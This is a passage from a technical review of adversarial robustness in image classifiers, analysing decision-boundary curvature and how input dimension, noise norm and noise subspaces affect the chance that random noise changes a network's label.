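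V(s) = 2s · (A + k₂s²/3 + k₄s⁴/15 + …)

where k₂, k₄ and so on depend on the surface's curvature. For small s the volume is close to 2sA, so it measures the boundary's area. Any departure from a straight line as s grows could indicate curvature.

To estimate the volume, they drew 100,000 random points from a region and attacked each point with a fast gradient method. The share of points whose label changed within distance s estimates the layer's share of the region. This estimate is too low if the attack misses nearby errors. One region consisted of cubes around the training images, in most cases allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.2. Another consisted of cubes around boundary points, which they found by repeatedly halving the line between two training images of different classes.

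The paper applies this to small fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten random starts for each setting. It varies the dropout rate, the fraction of units randomly switched off during training. For the convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, and the volume between classes generally rose with the dropout rate. The fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. The paper describes volume and accuracy in the convolutional networks as inversely proportional, which is a stronger claim than these trends support.

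There is little evidence on curvature. Around the MNIST training images, but not on the other datasets, the volume grew faster than in proportion to s. Burfitt and colleagues attribute this to curvature, but a flat boundary can produce the same pattern. In a cube that allows changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, the random points' displacements toward a typical plane have a standard deviation of 0.115. If the plane is farther than this from the image, the points become denser toward the image's side, so a thicker layer gains more points on that side than it loses on the other. Boundaries tend to be farther from MNIST images than from CIFAR-10 images, which could explain why the effect appeared only on MNIST.

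Weyl's formula also omits the average curvature, which matters most for noise. The layer extends equally far on both sides of the surface, so the average curvature adds as much volume on one side as it removes on the other. The term k₂ contains only products of pairs of curvatures, so its value doesn't show whether a boundary bends around the images or away from them.

Burfitt and colleagues kept the layers thin to avoid the effects of curvature. They measured s as the largest change to any pixel, with values between 0.0003 and 0.003. For a typical plane, the corresponding Euclidean distance is larger by a factor of about √(2n/π), or 44 for CIFAR-10. Their paper gives a factor near 0.8 because its derivation omits a factor of √n, but the Euclidean distance cannot be smaller than the largest change to any pixel. The error does not affect their comparisons between networks on the same dataset.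 Even after the correction, the layers are at most about 0.13 from the boundary. The conversion between the two distances relies on the earlier finding that boundaries are flat in most directions, so the paper is not independent evidence of flatness.

### Flatness at the scale of the noise

Curvature at the nearest boundary point describes the surface only near that point. In 3,072 dimensions, random noise must be 24ε long to cross a plane at distance ε 1% of the time, and local measurements may not describe the boundary that far away. In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues used the sign of the average curvature to detect adversarial examples, and their detector became less accurate when they made the perturbations two or five times as long.

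At much larger distances, boundaries are not flat. If planes separated the classes, any mixture of images with the same label would keep that label. The same researchers mixed ImageNet photographs to which a network gave the same label. Mixtures of two kept the label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

The best evidence of flatness at the length of the noise is the agreement that Ford and colleagues found between error rates and distances. If this agreement holds to within a fifth for a typical CIFAR-10 image, the boundary comes at most 0.2ε closer over a length of 24ε. An evenly curved boundary would then have a curvature of at most 0.0007/ε, which is flat enough for the formula to be useful at this length. But that curvature is about the same as the limit of 2/(nε), so half of the noise could still cross the boundary at a length of 55ε. At 10ε, it would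 only triple the crossing probability.

Even curvature of that size therefore cannot explain the excess label changes that Sutton and colleagues saw at ten times the attack length. The curvature that Paiton and colleagues measured makes the discrepancy larger, since noise should cross a boundary less often when it bends away from the image. Two likelier causes are that the attacks overestimated ε and that the noise crossed other parts of the boundary, which curvature at the nearest point does not reveal.

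The evidence supports approximate flatness for typical images at noise lengths of about 24ε, where errors are common enough to count, but not using the formula to predict probabilities such as 10⁻²⁹ for real networks, because a small departure from a plane changes them by many orders of magnitude. A more direct test would measure the median gap M by moving each noisy copy of an image in the direction of the worst-case perturbation and recording the distance to the boundary, counted as negative if the copy had already crossed. If the boundary is a plane, the median of these distances equals ε at every noise length. A hundred copies per image would be enough to detect a large departure from ε.

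## Which dimension and which noise size enter the exponent

If the boundary is flat and δ is well above ε, the crossing probability falls roughly as exp(−nε²/(2δ²)). This is exponentially small in n only if ε/δ stays fixed as n grows. But with a larger image, the noise length δ may increase or the boundary distance ε may change, and some kinds of noise vary in fewer than n dimensions.

### Noise of fixed size per pixel

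Grain from a camera sensor affects each pixel separately. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, its length δ is about σ√n, and n cancels from the exponent:

nε²/(2δ²) ≈ ε²/(2σ²)

This is why the exact probability for Gaussian noise, Φ(−ε/σ), does not contain n. Adding pixels to an image does not make camera grain of a given strength less likely to change the classifier's decision unless the distance to the boundary also grows.

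Sutton and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark on their two-balls model. They warn that noise with a fixed limit per coordinate has a Euclidean length that grows as √n, which affects whether their bound converges to zero, but they don't calculate the effect. If δ = σ√n, the bound, A(1 − ε²/(1 + δ)²)^(n/2), tends to the constant A·exp(−ε²/(2σ²)) as n grows. The uniform noise they used in training, between −0.1 and 0.1 in each coordinate, has a typical length of 3.2 for a CIFAR-10 image and 22 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

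The table starts with a flat boundary that Gaussian noise crosses 1% of the time in 3,072 dimensions, then increases n to the dimension of colour images with 64 by 64 and 224 by 224 pixels.

| How ε changes | How the noise changes | n = 3,072 | n = 12,288 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed length | 1% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| Fixed | Fixed σ | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Grows as √n | Fixed σ | 1% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |
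| Shrinks as 1/√n | Fixed length | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Shrinks as 1/√n | Fixed σ | 1% | 12% | 37% |

### Noise measured in other norms

Franceschi and colleagues study noise with limits on other measures of size, the ℓp norms. The ℓp norm of a perturbation r is (Σ|rᵢ|^p)^(1/p). For p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, for p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes, and as p tends to infinity it becomes the largest change to any coordinate. They take noise uniformly from all perturbations below a given norm, and find the limit at which a share ρ of the noise crosses the boundary. They then divide this limit by the smallest norm of any crossing perturbation. If the boundary is a plane with unit normal ν, the ratio is of order

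n^(1/p) · ‖ν‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For a randomly oriented plane this is of order √n for every p above 1, and √(n ln n) for p = 1.

At p = ∞, the ratio of the random noise size to the worst-case change per pixel grows with n because the worst-case change shrinks. An attacker who may alter every coordinate needs to alter each by only ε/‖ν‖₁, which is about ε/√(2n/π) for a random ν. Uniform noise between −a and a has σ = a/√3, so 1.5% of it crosses the decision boundary when a is about 0.8ε, whatever the value of n. The ratio is therefore about 0.64√n, although the classifier tolerates no more random noise per pixel as n grows.

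Franceschi and colleagues checked their estimate on VGG-19 with 200 ImageNet images, using a constant fitted to a linear classifier of MNIST digits. The estimate closely matched the network's noise tolerance for all the norms they tried. At p = ∞ the fitted estimate is 0.41√n. One would expect a ratio below 0.64√n if the network's sensitivity is concentrated on some of the pixels. The theory also covers boundaries that are not exactly flat, if they stay between two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)ε and (1 + γ)ε as far out as the noise reaches. Its lower and upper limits then change by the same factors, 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

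They also reduced the number of brightness levels in 8,000 ImageNet images. Rounding to the nearest level acts much like uniform noise of up to half a step in each coordinate. Most images kept their label with only 3 bits, or eight levels. With evenly spaced levels, the calculation above gives a 1.5% chance of a changed label when the boundary is 0.08 away. So a fairly small boundary distance is enough to explain the tolerance, and the number of pixels does not enter the calculation.

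### Whether the boundary distance grows with the image

Shafahi and colleagues increase n without changing the task by replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b by b block of identical pixels. This multiplies n by b² and the distance between any two images by b. They prove that if every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within ε for a given share of images, then every classifier of the magnified digits has them within bε for the same share, and conversely.

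One direction follows by magnifying the adversarial example along with the image. For the other, any classifier of the original digits can be applied to a large image after averaging each block of pixels. Averaging shrinks a perturbation of length bε in the large image to length at most ε, so it can change the classifier's decision only if a perturbation of length at most ε could change it on the original image.

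Averaging also reduces independent noise. Each block contains b² separate noise values, whose average has standard deviation σ/b, so the crossing probability for a flat boundary falls to Φ(−bε/σ), with ε and σ as in the original image. If ε is 2σ, this probability is 2.3% for the original digits, 0.003% for b = 2 and 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for b = 4. If the noise is instead added before the image is magnified, every pixel in a block receives the same noise value, and the crossing probability stays at 2.3% for every b. Both kinds of noise have the same typical length in the same n-dimensional space, and the boundary is equally far away, but the magnified noise varies in only 784 dimensions.

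Adding pixels does not necessarily increase the attainable boundary distance. For example, a uniform grey border raises n but leaves the distances between images unchanged. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) finds that networks become more vulnerable as such a border grows around MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images. Vulnerability also rose with resolution for photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side, although their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, hardly changed.

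Networks may also fail to use the extra distance that magnification offers. Shafahi and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, networks for magnified digits were far easier to attack. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool the network doubled each time the image width doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, as the theorem allows. They therefore attribute the first result to the training, not the dimension. They also compared CIFAR-10 with 56-by-56-pixel digits, which have nearly the same n (3,072 and 3,136). The CIFAR-10 network was much more vulnerable with either kind of training, so n alone does not determine ε.

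A network's initial weights may be part of the problem. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard designs with random initial weights, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates grows as √n. If the gradient is spread over many coordinates, its Euclidean length stays roughly constant. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* cites related results for random ReLU networks, in which an input has length of order √n but typically lies at a distance of order 1 from the boundary. Before training, ε therefore behaves as in the fixed rows of the table, although the magnified digits show that it could grow as √n.

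Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found results between these cases. They measured the mean squared change per coordinate needed to fool networks at four resolutions, on two image collections, VegSeed and Food-30. Multiplying by n and taking the square root converts these figures to Euclidean lengths, which the next table gives relative to the length at 64 pixels.

| Image width in pixels | √n, relative | Food-30 perturbation length | VegSeed perturbation length |
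|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 128 | 2 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| 256 | 4 | 2.10 | 1.33 |
| 400 | 6.25 | 2.65 | 1.59 |

The change per coordinate fell by more than half on Food-30 and by three quarters on VegSeed, so by that measure adversarial examples became easier to make, but the Euclidean distance rose. For noise of fixed σ and a flat boundary, the exponent ε²/(2σ²) would grow by a factor of 7 on Food-30 and 2.5 on VegSeed, while n grows by a factor of 39. Higher resolution would therefore protect these networks from camera grain, but much less than if the chance of a changed decision fell exponentially in n. The distances come from attacks, so they are only upper limits on ε.

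### Two half-balls with and without a gap

The boundary distance can also shrink because of where the data lie. The earlier example, in which two classes fill the halves of a unit ball, is a special case of Sutton and colleagues' half-balls model. In general, the flat faces of the two halves are 2ε apart, and the decision boundary lies midway between them. The classifier makes no errors without noise, even if the gap is zero. The two-balls model cannot represent that case, because its classes coincide when ε = 0.

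In high dimensions, the points of a half-ball crowd against its flat face. Half of them are within about 0.67/√n of it, which is 0.012 in 3,072 dimensions. Nearly every point is therefore little more than ε from the boundary. Theorem 18 states that an attack of length L, for L between ε and 1 + ε, succeeds on at least a share

1 − (1 − (L − ε)²)^(n/2)

of the data. For L = ε + 0.05 and n = 3,072, that is 97.9%.

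Theorem 19 covers random noise of radius δ. Every data point is at least ε from the boundary, so the crossing probability is at most the cap bound for a point at distance ε, ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). Sutton and colleagues print ¼ as the constant, but their proof adds two equal terms of ¼, which gives ½. The bound with ¼ also fails when ε = 0 and δ is above 1.

When there is no gap, the bound is ½ in every dimension, and Theorem 20 shows that the probability does not tend to zero. The theorem's lower limit is twice as large as it should be, because the proof divides the volume of a cap by the volume of half the noise ball instead of the whole ball. At δ = 10 the printed limit is about 0.77, which is impossible because noise crosses a plane with probability at most ½. Half the printed limit is valid and still positive, so the theorem's conclusion that the probability does not tend to zero holds.

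The exact limit for no gap, arctan(δ)/π, follows from the 1/√n concentration. For large n, a data point's distance from its flat face is about |G|/√n, where G is a standard normal number. The noise moves it toward the boundary by about δH/√n, where H is another, independent one. The point crosses if

δH > ε√n + |G|

With no gap, this condition doesn't depend on n. In the plane with coordinates G and H, all directions are equally likely and the crossings fill a wedge of angle 2·arctan(δ), so a crossing has probability arctan(δ)/π. With a gap, ε√n grows without limit as n grows, and crossings become exponentially rare. At δ = 1, the condition splits into two independent ones, and the probability is Φ(−ε√(n/2))².

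| n | No gap | ε = 0.05 | Bound for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 13% | 44% |
| 3,072 | 25% | 0.063% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 150,528 | 25% | about 10⁻⁸⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁸³ |

In any given dimension, a small enough gap has little effect on the chance that noise crosses the decision boundary. With ε = 0.005 and n = 3,072, the noise still crosses it 18% of the time, because the gap is small compared with the typical movement of 1/√n.

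### Noise confined to a subspace

The magnified digits showed that noise can have fewer dimensions than the image. Suppose the noise is uniform in a ball of radius δ inside an m-dimensional subspace. As in the semi-random case, let c be the length of the projection of ν, the unit vector toward the plane, onto this subspace. The shortest crossing perturbation in the subspace then has length ε/c, and the crossing probability is

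F(m, θ) with cos θ = ε/(cδ)

and it is zero if cδ is less than ε. When ε/(cδ) is small, the exponent is about

mε²/(2c²δ²)

The number m/c² thus takes the place of n.

If the subspace is random and m is large, c² is close to m/n, so m/c² is close to n and the exponent stays near nε²/(2δ²). The noise has fewer dimensions, but each captures only a small part of the direction toward the boundary. For noise of a fixed length, the average crossing probability over all random subspaces equals the ordinary crossing probability, because a random direction in a random subspace is also a random direction in the full space. When m is small, most subspaces contain no crossing perturbation of that length, and a few contain many.

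If the subspace contains ν, then c = 1 and the exponent drops to mε²/(2δ²). For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions and noise of radius 10ε, this drop greatly increases the chance that the noise changes the classifier's decision.

| Dimensions of a noise subspace containing ν | Crossing probability |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 0.08% |
| 300 | 4% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 1 | 45% |

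If the subspace is perpendicular to ν, c is zero and no amount of noise reaches the plane.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* bases its theory of attacks on c. It calls a subspace "adversarially viable" if the gradient direction's projection onto it has at least a chosen length for most inputs. For smooth classifiers with strong gradients, it proves that such a subspace contains perturbations that fool the classifier on a substantial share of inputs. In its simplest example, the inputs are standard normal and the boundary is a plane through the origin. For n = 150,528, a typical input has length 388, and a random subspace of 388 dimensions contains perturbations of length about 20 that change the label of about 68% of inputs. An attacker chooses these perturbations, as in the semi-random case. Random noise of the same length in the same subspace would typically move an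 input only 0.05 toward the plane.

Classifiers are easier to fool if their gradients at different inputs point in similar directions. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert consider the subspace of the m directions in which the gradient directions vary most. If the total variation is 1 and this subspace accounts for 90% of it, their theorem guarantees that c is at least ½ for about 87% of inputs, so the dimension in the exponent is at most 4m for those inputs. In their experiments, including one with a network trained to tell zeros from eights in MNIST, a single direction accounted for far more of this variation than any other. As perturbations along that direction grew longer, the share of inputs on which they fooled the networks rose rapidly.

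We can estimate the effect on random noise from the 200 shared directions that Fawzi and colleagues found for LeNet in 2017. With c = 0.64, m/c² is about 490 instead of 3,072, and noise of length 10ε within that subspace would cross a flat boundary about 1.3% of the time. This estimate is rough because the actual boundary curves strongly along those directions.

Paiton and colleagues measured distances to the boundary in subspaces built from successive attacks. The distances grew with the number of attack directions, but less than proportionally. A flat boundary would fit this pattern, since the distance to it along random directions in an m-dimensional subspace containing ν grows roughly as √m, but other shapes could fit too.

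### Brightness, blur and changes to some pixels

Lighting and blur alter many pixels together, so n is the wrong dimension for estimating their effect. Raising every pixel by the same amount a produces a perturbation of length a√n in a single direction. It moves the input ca√n toward or away from the boundary, depending on the sign of a, where c is the cosine of the angle between that direction and ν. If ν is random, c is about 1/√n and the input moves about a. But if the classifier adds up the pixels, as in the toy images of lines, c = 1 and the input moves a√n. In 150,528 dimensions, this is 388 times as far as independent noise of the same length would typically move it.

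Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. For a given image and type of blur, the width of the blur alone determines the perturbation. As the width increases, the image moves along a curve through input space, and its class changes if the curve reaches the decision boundary. This condition involves no factor exponential in n. If the boundary is nearly flat over the distance the image moves, a tester can estimate the risk from moderate blur by calculating how much of the displacement points in the worst-case direction.

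Sutton and colleagues also distinguish random noise from natural changes, using evidence about adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has already altered. Earlier studies had found that changes in real surroundings can stop these images from fooling a classifier, while random noise rarely does. This evidence suggests that natural changes have larger components perpendicular to the boundary than random noise of similar length, but it does not measure those components.

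Structured noise can also be safer than uniform noise. Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet images and measured the noise length at which VGG-19 changed its label for 15% of noisy copies. If the white pixels had an average influence on the decision, the flat-boundary formula would give a length of about 0.96ε√n. Most results were between ½ε√n and 2ε√n, the range that Franceschi and colleagues predicted, but some images with many white pixels required more noise. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, which would make the direction toward the boundary far from random. If the noise is about equally strong in each noisy pixel, a required length above 2ε√n means that these pixels contribute less than a quarter of their proportional share to the squared length of ν.
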